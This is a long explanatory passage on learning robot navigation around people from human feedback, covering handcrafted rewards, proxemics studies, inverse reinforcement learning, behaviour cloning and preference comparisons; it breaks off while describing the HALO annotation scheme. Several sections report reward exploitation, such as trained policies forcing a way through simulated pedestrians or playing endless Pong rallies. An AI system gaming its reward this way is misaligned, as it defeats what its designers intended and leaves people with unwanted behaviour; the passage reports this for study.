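# Learning robot navigation around people from human preferences: inferred rewards, user-specific behaviour and user studies

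## Background: robots among people and the reward they are trained on

In social navigation, a robot moves among people and reaches its goal without collisions while respecting their comfort and expectations. Delivery robots on campuses, guide robots in shopping malls and care robots in nursing homes need it. Other names for the field include socially aware, human-aware and crowd-aware navigation. According to the survey *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025), these terms mostly mean the same thing.

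Researchers have not settled on one definition of social robot navigation. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goal while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps improves. It lists as objectives safety, comfort, legibility (others can tell where the robot is heading), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding of other agents and proactivity. How much each counts depends on context. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may be less polite than usual. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) gives a less demanding definition, in which the robot must detect people and put their safety first, and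 its design must keep disturbance and discomfort small.

### An encounter in a corridor

*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) studied a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Toyota Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji. The robot is 65 cm wide and 125 cm tall and travels at 0.4 m/s. The study assumed that hallways are at least 1.6 m wide. A broad adult takes up about 70 cm, so if the robot and a resident of that width pass each other against opposite walls of the narrowest hallway, about 25 cm remains between them.

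During this encounter, the robot's software repeatedly turns what the sensors detect (the person, the walls, the distance to the goal) into the next movement command. The rule that does this is the policy, and in recent research it is usually a neural network. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which describes an influential system, the policy picks each command from 80 options, made up of five speeds in 16 directions. The resulting sequence of positions and actions is a trajectory. For example, the robot might roll down the middle of the hallway and swerve at the last metre, or it might drift to the left wall while the resident is still eight metres away.

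Shiba and colleagues programmed the early drift to the side by hand. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. It needs a reward function, a formula or network that scores each situation and action. The robot drives through thousands of simulated crowds, and the training algorithm gradually changes the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, so the quantity to maximise is

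r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Since the goal itself carries a reward, discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one. No engineer specifies how the robot should pass the resident. Whatever the engineers care about in that encounter has to reach the policy through the reward, or through the simulation in which training takes place.

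### The handcrafted reward

Much of the research on robots in crowds relies on one short reward formula that engineers wrote by hand. Chen and colleagues adopted it from earlier work. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) quotes it as the usual approach, then proposes a method called FAPL that learns the reward from people's choices instead. In the formula, d is the smallest gap, in metres, between the robot and any person during a time step.

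| What happens in the time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot collides with a person | −0.25 |
| The gap d is under 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The robot loses 0.05 per time step at a gap of 10 cm. The loss grows to 0.1 as the gap closes and shrinks to zero at 20 cm. The robot therefore loses nothing at 25 cm, the widest gap it and a broad resident can leave in the hallway above. The formula has no term for sudden stops, for the side on which the robot passes or for its speed as it passes, so speed matters only because a faster robot arrives sooner.

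The discount factor, a general training parameter, partly determines how the robot balances arriving sooner against other people's comfort. Chen and colleagues use a factor of 0.9, which applies once per second for a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s. If the robot reaches its goal after ten seconds, the reward of 1 is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, at the start. A detour that adds two seconds reduces this to 0.28, a loss of roughly 0.07. Passing someone at 10 cm for a single time step, halfway through the trip, brings a discounted penalty of only 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.03, so the robot scores better by passing close. With a factor of 0.99, the detour reduces the reward by less than 0.02 and the close pass reduces it by almost 0.05, so the detour scores better.

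### What people react to

The 20 cm threshold is low by the standards of proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another and, by extension, from robots. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who introduced the term, placed embraces and whispering in an intimate zone of up to 0.45 m and ordinary conversation at around 1.2 m, though these distances vary between cultures. Experiments have given mixed results on whether they carry over to robots.

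Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk down a corridor while a humanoid robot drove past them at 0.35 m/s. They varied the distance between the centres of the two bodies from 50 to 130 cm. Average comfort on a seven-point scale was 4.12 at 50 cm and 6.65 at 110 cm. A curve of the form

comfort = 1 + a(1 − exp(−distance²/2σ²))

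fitted the ratings well, where a sets the maximum and σ sets how much distance people need before their comfort levels off. A rating of 6 corresponded to about 80 cm between centres, which leaves 36 cm of free space. Ratings went on rising until roughly 90 cm. Across much of the range in which people still noticed a difference, then, the handcrafted reward is flat. (Six out of seven is an arbitrary standard, as Neggers and colleagues admit. Participants also gave lower ratings when the robot came closer from one trial to the next than when it moved further away, so distance alone did not fix the answer even here.)

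A robot can also keep too much distance from people. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reviews earlier hallway research in which very wide detours looked inefficient to people.

In a second experiment, with an industrial robot moving at 0.35 to 1.7 m/s, Neggers and colleagues found that people were less comfortable at higher speeds, though the slowest setting did not fit the pattern neatly. People also rated being overtaken lower (4.55 on average) than meeting the robot head-on (5.51). In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) tested faster robots on 32 volunteers in a wider hallway. Comfort averaged 4.04 out of 5 at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s. It rose steeply with distance up to about half a metre and then flattened, and Jafari and colleagues advise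 programming robots to stay farther than that from people. Comfort correlated most closely with a version of time to collision, which combines distance with the rate at which robot and person approach each other. All these correlations were moderate, and the volunteers were mostly young and already inclined to trust robots.

In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, the same group (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) compared two autonomous navigation programs with remote steering by a human operator. Walkers felt more comfortable around the remote-controlled robots, and their other ratings suggest this was because those robots moved more smoothly.

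Timing matters too, at least in a straight hallway. Shiba and colleagues asked 42 employees of their company to walk towards the delivery robot while it kept a constant speed, stopped at 1.2 m, slowed down at 1.2 m, or moved aside at eight metres. At eight metres, with the person walking at about 1 m/s, the two are just under six seconds from meeting. Participants rated the early move safer and smoother than all the alternatives, and more polite than all but stopping. The robot that moved aside also ended up 20 cm closer to the wall than the others, and the extra room may have affected the ratings. Still, if the gap stays above 20 cm in all four cases, the handcrafted reward differs between them only because of arrival time.

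### High scores from bad behaviour

Training on a reward with gaps like these can also produce behaviour that is unpleasant to be near, because the policy learns whatever scores well. Wang and colleagues call this reward exploitation and give the example of a robot that keeps turning 180 degrees to avoid collisions. When they ran a policy trained on the handcrafted reward on a physical robot, one participant complained that it "always stopped immediately" and described feeling nervous and annoyed. A hardware safeguard may be partly responsible, since it halted the robot whenever the policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees, but it was the policy's own commands that triggered it.

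Researchers already work around another exploit. If simulated pedestrians can perceive the robot, they step aside for it, and the policy can learn to force its way through. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by making the robot invisible to the simulated people, as Wang and colleagues do. The robot then trains among people who never react to it, whereas in a real corridor both parties usually adjust. The need for this fix also shows how little the reward formula covers, since it has no penalty for making someone jump out of the way as long as the gap stays wide enough.

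### Refining the formula by hand

One response is to write a better formula, which researchers continue to do. Zhou and colleagues start with the reward in the table and subtract a penalty for abrupt changes in the curvature of the robot's path. In dense simulated crowds, collisions fell from 12.9% to 9.8% of runs and average travel time fell from 17.2 to 13.4 seconds, but their measure of discomfort, which counts approaches within half a metre, rose from 7.6% to 9.0%.

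Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, build Hall's zones into the reward. They surround each person with a field of cost made up of four overlapping bell curves, centred at 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m, with the largest weight on the innermost. Adding up the fields of everyone nearby gives a map, and a weighted average of that map around the robot gives a single cost, C. The social part of the reward at time t is

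−λ(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁)

so the robot loses reward as it moves into people's space and gains as it moves out. Unlike the 20 cm rule, this gives the training algorithm a signal at almost every step. Over a whole encounter the losses and gains nearly cancel, and what discounting leaves over is a small charge for time spent close to people.

Soualhi and colleagues tested a new social reward term in a simulated corridor. Without a social term, one navigation network came within 0.16 m of a person on average. With the new term, its average closest distance was 0.67 m, compared with about 0.35 m for two other social rewards. Trips took a second longer with the new term, and the robot still collided with someone in 23% of runs, down from 27% without a social term. Because the pedestrians were simulated, these results don't measure human comfort, and the researchers leave a study of human preferences to future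 work.

The new formula also still depends on its designers' choices. The number λ sets the weight of personal space relative to progress, and when it is too large the robot reaches its goal less often. The field is circular because training worked better with circular fields than with ones stretched along a person's direction of walking. But Neggers and colleagues had earlier found that people standing still mind a robot passing behind them more than one passing in front. A more detailed formula gives the engineer more numbers to set but doesn't determine whose comfort they should match.

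### Users, bystanders and norms

The resident who ordered the parcel is the robot's user, the person it serves, who may give it instructions. The neighbour walking the other way in the hallway is a bystander, someone near the robot who is not its user and has given it no instructions. Singamaneni and colleagues make a related distinction between independent tasks, such as delivery among passers-by, and assistive tasks, such as accompanying a person or pushing a wheelchair. In assistive tasks, the user is right beside the robot and feels every movement. In delivery, the user may be upstairs wanting the parcel quickly, while the neighbour would like more room.

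An individual preference is what one person likes or dislikes in the robot's movement. A social norm is an expectation that people in a setting share, such as not cutting between two people who are talking. Norms can matter even when they are arbitrary. Francis and colleagues point out that the left side is no better than the right until people in a place have settled on one. Shiba and colleagues had their robot move to the left because that is the custom in Japan, and they excluded volunteers who had lived there for less than a year.

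Norms don't fully determine how a robot should behave around people. When the same robot met people at a blind corner, none of its behaviours was clearly best. One participant preferred that the robot do nothing special, while another felt safer when it visibly responded. A fixed formula cannot suit both, and pooling their answers may suit neither. De Heuvel's University of Bonn doctoral thesis, *Learning Personalized and Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, argues that traditional navigation methods generally miss such individual preferences, which makes people less likely to trust and accept those methods.

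The alternative to writing the reward by hand is to estimate it from human feedback. People can steer the robot along a path they consider good (a demonstration), choose the better of two trajectories (a comparison), or say in words what they want. An algorithm then finds a reward function that would explain this feedback, called the inferred reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train a policy on this reward, or adjust an existing policy to fit it, and the result is judged by people who meet or watch the robot. Errors can enter at any of these steps. A clumsy demonstration may reflect the controls more than the person's preferences, and a policy can exploit an inferred reward just as it can a handcrafted one. The people who judge the robot may not be those who gave the feedback, and a neighbour who meets it in the hallway may have done neither.

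## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, such as recordings of people walking or steering a robot. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced an influential form of it to model how taxi drivers choose routes. A later variant of that model is now the most popular formulation, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

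### From recorded paths to weights

Researchers first record a set of trajectories and describe each one by a few numbers, called features. For a robot crossing a lobby, these might be the travel time, the time spent close to someone and the density of the crowd it drives through. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features,

reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

so a negative weight marks something to avoid. The remaining task is to find the weights.

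The difficulty is that too many weights fit. If they are all zero, every trajectory earns the same reward and whatever the person did was optimal. People are also inconsistent, so there may be no other weights that make all of their paths optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore treat a demonstration as a probable choice, not a perfect one. In their model,

P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

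where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. This one has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most spread out, so it adds no preferences beyond those averages. (The formula assumes that each action has a certain result. For uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation.)

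The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and repeats one update for each feature:

new weight = old weight + step size × (observed average − expected average)

The observed average comes from the demonstrations, and the expected average is what the model predicts with its current weights. When the two match for every feature, the weights stop changing, and these final weights make the demonstrations most probable.

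Suppose someone steers a robot across a lobby ten times, past a person standing there, and only three routes are possible.

| Route | Extra travel time | Time within 1 m of the person | Times chosen | Probability at the start | After one update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 s | 3 s | 1 | 33% | 39% | 10% |
| Slight curve | 1 s | 1 s | 8 | 33% | 39% | 80% |
| Wide curve | 4 s | 0 s | 1 | 33% | 22% | 10% |

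The driver averages 1.2 seconds of extra travel and 1.1 seconds near the person. With both weights at zero, the three routes are equally likely, so the model's averages are 1.67 and 1.33 seconds. Subtracting these from the driver's averages gives −0.47 and −0.23. Multiplying by a step size of 0.5 gives new weights of −0.23 for extra travel and −0.12 for closeness. The direct route and the slight curve now both have a reward of −0.35, and the wide curve has −0.93. Taking the exponential of each reward and dividing by the sum of all three exponentials gives the probabilities in the table.

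Expected extra travel is now 1.26 seconds, which almost matches the demonstrations. But the direct route has become more likely, so the expected time near the person has risen to 1.56 seconds, and the next update mostly changes the closeness weight. Repeated updates lead to weights of about −1.25 for extra travel and −1.66 for closeness, which reproduce the driver's choices exactly. Their ratio means that this driver accepts about 1.3 seconds of extra travel to avoid one second near the person. Larger weights with the same ratio would describe a more consistent driver. If both were doubled, the model would give the slight curve a probability of 97%.

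A real robot has far too many possible trajectories to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route on a road network by using an efficient calculation that works backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. They used over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers and described routes with 22 features, such as road type and number of turns. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route covered 79% of the distance actually driven, compared with 72% for a route chosen by expected travel time.

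### Learning from pedestrians

Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the maximum-entropy model to people walking around one another. Each person in such an encounter adjusts to the others, so the model assigns a probability to the combined movement of everyone involved. Its features are travel time, squared acceleration, squared speed, and two terms that grow as people come close to each other or to obstacles. A second part of the model covers either-or decisions. It has features for the side on which people pass each other and for walking through the middle of a group, so it can pick up local norms. (Kretzschmar and colleagues write the weighted sum as a cost, which reverses the signs but changes nothing else.)

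The first dataset recorded four people walking between numbered spots in a test room for an hour, reading and memorising newspaper articles so that they would not think about how they walked. The second recorded 12 minutes of pedestrians at a hotel entrance. Together, the datasets gave 152 encounters. The learned model predicted movements in held-back encounters more accurately than social forces, a well-known model that treats pedestrians as if forces pushed and pulled them.

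Ten people each watched animations of 40 encounters and judged whether the movement came from humans or a machine. They judged the movement to be human in 79% of the animations of real recordings, 68% of those from the learned model and 35% of those from the social forces model.

The researchers also put the model on a robotic wheelchair. The wheelchair repeatedly predicts the most likely joint movement of everyone nearby, including itself, and follows its own part of the prediction. It can approach two people blocking a corridor because the model predicts that they will make room. In simulated encounters with recorded pedestrians, it kept an average minimum clearance of 0.34 m and never had to stop. A conventional planner achieved a similar clearance, 0.38 m, only with a safety margin so wide that it stood still for 60% of the time steps.

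Moving like a human is a questionable goal for a robot, though. The viewers of the animations did not rate comfort, and people may not want a robot to pass them the way a pedestrian would. Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that imitating pedestrians is sometimes undesirable and suggest teaching the robot by remote control in those cases.

In *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues inferred a reward from pedestrians filmed at two sites in Zurich, with 103 episodes from 51 people at one and 47 episodes from 28 people at the other. Some pedestrians came as close as 0.5 m to the nearest person, and most were walking in the same direction as that person. An algorithm can learn from such data that half a metre is acceptable, even though the pedestrians may have had no more room. In one comparison, the inferred reward reproduced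 walking speeds with an average error of 0.27 m/s, against 0.36 m/s for a cost function based on proxemics. This comparison measures how closely the robot matches pedestrians, so it cannot show whether the robot should behave like them.

### A wheelchair that learned from its driver

Kim and Pineau, in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this problem by having a person drive the robot itself. An expert steered a robotic wheelchair around people, mostly in a busy open-plan lab at McGill University, and the researchers collected 17 recordings of one to three minutes each. Their software divided the floor ahead into cells. It described each cell by the density of people there, their speed, their direction and the distance to the goal, and rated each of these high, medium or low, which gives 12 yes-or-no features. A typical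 set of inferred weights, here expressed as costs, looked like this:

| Level | Density | Speed | Risk from people's direction | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Medium | −0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Low | −1.2 | 0 | −2.3 | −0.4 |

The direction risk is high when people are moving into a cell from an adjacent one and low when they are moving out. Far from the goal, a crowded cell that people are leaving has a cost of 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −1.0, while an empty cell that someone is about to enter has a cost of −1.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 0.8. The wheelchair therefore steers towards a crossing pedestrian's current position and passes behind them, although nobody programmed this rule.

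Kim and Pineau inferred the weights with a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to single actions instead of whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues had criticised such models because they can give equally good routes different probabilities. If three routes are equally good but two of them share their first step, an action-based model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. In the taxi data, however, the action-based model predicted routes almost as well as the maximum-entropy model.

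In a test with a pedestrian crossing from the side, the wheelchair's closest approach with the inferred costs averaged 1.50 m between centres, compared with 1.49 m for a human driver. A conventional planner came within 0.75 m. Kim and Pineau then ran the wheelchair in a crowded university hallway, which wasn't in the demonstrations. The person in the seat took over when necessary, for 18% of the movement commands with the inferred costs and 68% with the conventional planner. Most interventions with the inferred costs happened because the camera had a narrow field of view. The conventional planner was a weak baseline, since Kim and Pineau say it had worked mostly in static surroundings. They also didn't ask the pedestrians for their opinions, so the evidence shows only that the wheelchair drove like the human driver.

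### What the features leave out

Pedestrian speed received a weight of zero in the table because the learning algorithm penalises features that explain little. Kim and Pineau suspect that people in a crowd walk at such similar speeds that the feature carried no information. The wheelchair's own speed was constant and was not a feature, so the algorithm could not learn anything about robot speed from the demonstrations. But robot speed affected people's comfort in the corridor experiments by Neggers's and Jafari's groups.

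This is a general weakness of a weighted sum. If a driver slows down near children and no feature distinguishes children from adults, the algorithm has to attribute the slowing to something else or treat it as noise. Kim and Pineau call the choice of features an open problem. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues had the same problem with a model that described only the nearest person. Adding up its values for everyone nearby did not generally make it behave more like real pedestrians, and they concluded that it needed new features.

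One response is to replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which can combine its inputs in more complicated ways. Fahad, Chen and Guo did this in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, using a large public dataset of pedestrian trajectories. The network in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns from only a few demonstrations to predict a map of costs from the layout of the scene and people's trajectories. In a simulated narrow crossing with one person, the robot learned to give way. But a network can only use the information it receives, and its parameters are much harder to interpret than the 12 weights above.

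### Copying the driver's actions

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to give the same command that the demonstrator gave in the same situation, without inferring a reward. This is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning, but it requires examples of most of the situations the robot will meet. If a cloned policy drifts from the demonstrated paths, its training data contain no examples of how to get back. An inferred reward can still score the unfamiliar situation, provided that its features apply there.

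To supply enough examples, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) recorded 8.7 hours of driving on the University of Texas at Austin campus for the *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. That is at least ten times as much driving as Kim and Pineau's demonstrations took. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, used a joystick to steer a four-legged robot and a wheeled one while walking about two metres behind. The 138 trajectories cover 25 miles and include doorways, street crossings, queues and crowds outside a football stadium.

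Karnan and colleagues trained a network on the legged robot's drives. The network uses two seconds of sensor data and a conventional planner's suggested route to predict the driver's next path and joystick commands, and training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the recording. Fourteen people then met the robot indoors, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. On a five-point scale, they rated the cloned policy 4.39 for being considerate and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for the conventional planner, which has no social rules, like the baseline in the wheelchair study. Karnan and colleagues say that the more complex situations in their dataset may need better imitation algorithms.

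The dataset also contains more than one way of driving. Karnan and colleagues took 16 drives by two demonstrators along the same road and trained a classifier to identify the driver from ten seconds of data. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that there are several socially acceptable strategies. However, the classifier's input included the joystick signals, so it may have relied partly on how each person handles a joystick. Different strategies can also cause problems for a network that minimises squared error. If half the drivers pass someone on the left and half on the right, the network can learn the average and drive straight at the person. All four demonstrators drove in the same city, so the data may contain local habits such as keeping to the right.

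### Drawing the path a person wants

*Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues, 2020) takes demonstrations from the person the robot is about to pass, who has a different view from someone walking behind the robot with a joystick. Participants pushed on the robot's force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to pass them, and the researchers inferred a reward from the pushes.

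In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022), de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues at the University of Bonn had people draw the robot's path. The user stands in a virtual room, sees the robot and its goal, and draws a line on the floor with a handheld controller. A trigger sets the robot's speed along the line, between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s. The virtual robot drives the path immediately, and the user keeps or redraws it. Twenty-four people without robotics expertise did this in a corridor and a room. They stood in four positions in each and recorded three to five paths per position, which took about 20 minutes in total.

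Software then smooths each drawing and calculates the forward and turning speeds the robot needs to follow it, at five commands per second. It repeats each path 15 times from slightly shifted starting points to produce more data. The resulting pairs of situations and commands go into a permanent store of demonstrations.

Training combines trial and error with copying. The policy network practises in simulation, while two other networks, called critics, learn to estimate how much reward will follow each action. Every update uses 64 examples from the robot's own practice and 64 from the store. It changes the policy so that the critics' estimates rise and, at the same time, so that an imitation loss falls:

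L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖²

Here a is the command from the user's drawing in situation s, and π(s) is the command the policy gives. At first the imitation loss has twice the weight of the critics' estimates, and the researchers make the weights equal a little before the halfway point of training. Training takes four million simulated steps, and each user needs a separate policy for each environment.

The handwritten reward is −5 for a collision, −2.5 for running out of time and +5 for reaching the goal. It has no terms for distance, speed or passing side. The algorithm gives the goal reward only for the paths drawn as demonstrations, not for the robot's own practice runs. If practice runs also earned it, the robot would learn to take the shortest path at top speed and barely avoid the person, because of discounting. Giving the goal reward only to the drawn paths makes the situations along them more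 valuable, so the policy tends to return to them.

This method uses the imitation loss and the rewarded drawings to train the user's preferences into the policy, without inferring a reward function. Researchers therefore get no formula that they could inspect, use to score a new trajectory or give to a different robot. For example, one participant drew smooth curves that kept the robot within view, while another wanted it to follow the wall. The trained policies reproduced both styles, but researchers cannot tell from them whether the second participant cared about distance, predictability or something else. De Heuvel and colleagues accept this because a drawing can express preferences that the designers of a reward function did not allow for.

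At their closest point, the drawn paths were on average 1.1 m from the person, more than twice the smallest distance among the Zurich pedestrians. A slow robot in a quiet room has more space than a pedestrian on a busy pavement, but a robot trained on the pavement data could still pass people much closer than these users wanted. Participants later found the personalised robot more comfortable than two conventional planners. The policies also seemed to keep each user's style from new starting points and with new goals, although de Heuvel and colleagues show this with plotted paths and give no success rates.

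The person stood still in these drawings. A follow-up from the same group, *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022), lets the user walk while the robot drives the drawn path, and records both movements. The researchers made those demonstrations themselves, so it is less clear how well other people could give them.

Drawings, like joystick drives, are normally examples of good behaviour only. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* describes successful demonstrations as the usual input to inverse reinforcement learning. If a driver never cuts between two people who are talking, the maximum-entropy update will keep lowering the weight on doing so, as long as the reward includes that feature. But the demonstrations don't show how bad it would be compared with, say, arriving a minute late. The Bonn users produced some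 evidence of this kind whenever they rejected a path and drew another, because they judged one trajectory to be worse than the other, but the training used only the paths they kept.

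## Inferring a reward from comparisons between trajectories

A person compares two trajectories by watching both and picking the better one, so the data include examples of worse behaviour as well as better. The person only has to recognise behaviour they like, not steer a robot or draw its path. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that a reward inferred from such choices can train neural-network policies on difficult tasks. Researchers in social navigation have since adapted the method.

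### Why people choose instead of scoring

A score from 0 to 10 carries more information than a choice between two clips, but only if people use the scale consistently. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In their simulated robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores when a program supplied each clip's exact total reward as its score, probably because those totals varied so widely that a network had trouble predicting them.

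*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) shows how inconsistent people's scores can be. Forty-nine people watched robots from above and moved a slider between "extremely bad" and "extremely good". Everyone was given the same fifteen control questions, five of them twice. Of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, the researchers excluded eight for contradicting themselves and six for departing too far from the average. The remaining scores were still usable for training a network that rates whole trajectories. But the six who disagreed with the group may have had different tastes, which a user-specific reward is supposed to capture.

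Comparisons have drawbacks too. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people taught simulated bodies to run, swim or do a backflip. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, although each comparison involves two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing. They also found comparing more demanding. Policies trained on the ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. The ratings had only two levels, good and bad, so this is not evidence for fine-grained scores.

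White and colleagues also point out that a person who can only choose between two trajectories cannot report that both are bad. If one robot passes at 10 cm and the other at 20 cm, the person will choose the second, but that choice doesn't show that they wanted the robot to stay a metre away.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such choices in 1952. For trajectories A and B with summed rewards R(A) and R(B), it gives

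P(A chosen) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula from the previous section with only two trajectories to choose from. The probability depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' summed rewards. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

Suppose that a robot meets someone in a corridor, and that a partly trained reward network scores two ways of passing, in four time steps each:

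| Time step | A: drifts aside early | B: swerves at the last metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The difference is 1, so the model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Training then compares this prediction with the person's answer, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −y ln P(A chosen) − (1 − y) ln P(B chosen)

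Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 if they called it a tie. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if they chose A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. An answer that the network predicted was unlikely changes it more. Choosing B moves the two sums closer together and choosing A moves them further apart, but the gradient of the loss with respect to their difference has a size of 0.73 for B and only 0.27 for A.

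If ten people compare the same pair and eight choose A, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 80%, which requires a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.4. If all ten choose A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it. Christiano and colleagues limit this growth by penalising large network parameters. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

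The person judges only the whole clip, so a single answer doesn't show which moment decided it, and the network has to infer this from many pairs. If the person keeps rejecting trajectories with a late swerve in favour of otherwise similar ones, the network reduces its training loss fastest by giving the swerve itself a low score. Unlike the weighted sums used for the taxi drivers and the wheelchair, this method doesn't need a list of features.

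In the original experiments, contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. In simulated robot tasks, training on about 700 answers nearly matched training on the true reward. Such short clips would cut off many corridor encounters, where the early move that people liked best began almost six seconds before the robot and the person met.

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy was training. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the policy sometimes exploited gaps in the inferred reward. In the video game Pong, for example, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

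### Why the answers do not fix the reward

Adding 1 to every number in the table changes the sums to 5.2 and 4.2, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 73%. Adding any other constant also leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the inferred rewards so that they average zero.

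The constant matters once trips can vary in length. Adding 1 per step encourages a robot to take longer trips, while subtracting 1 encourages shorter ones. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length runs from their tasks, but a navigation run normally ends when the robot arrives. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022) proved that when trips can differ in length, choices based on summed rewards may not be enough to recover a reward that leads to the right behaviour, even with unlimited data. Comparing segments of different lengths would help, because the constant would then affect the predicted choices. If B took six steps and still summed to 0.2, adding 1 per step would bring A's total to 5.2 and B's to 6.2, and the predicted probability of choosing A would drop to 27%.

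Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons can determine about a reward if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Comparisons between segments of every length and starting point determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. Comparisons between complete trajectories determine less, because a reward function can add an amount at one moment and subtract it later without changing the total. The personal-space term of Soualhi and colleagues has nearly this form, because the robot loses reward as it approaches someone and regains it as it leaves. People who compare whole trips could hardly reveal whether such a term belongs in the reward.

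Even a complete set of comparisons cannot determine the reward for events that are impossible in the environment. If simulated pedestrians never react to the robot, for example, no trajectory can include someone jumping out of its way.

If everyone always chose the trajectory with the higher reward, the data would only rank the trajectories. Inconsistent answers, such as the eight-to-two split above, also indicate how much better A is. But estimating that difference depends on people making mistakes the way the formula assumes, more often when the two rewards are close. Skalse and colleagues note that real people are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly. An eight-to-two vote among ten people could also mean that eight strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B.

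### HALO: a ranking built from five questions

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) wanted to infer a reward from camera images without asking people to compare every pair of possible movements. They used 25 scenes from SCAND, the Texas dataset of joystick drives, with about 107,000 camera frames. Because the drives in SCAND almost always go well, they added 116 scenes of their own, roughly 100 of which stop just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour.

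For each frame, an annotator answers five yes-or-no questions:

- Can the robot turn left?
- Can it turn right?
- Can it slow down?
- Can it speed up?
- Is it in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally?

Answers carry over to the next frame until the annotator sees a relevant change, such as a pedestrian entering the scene.

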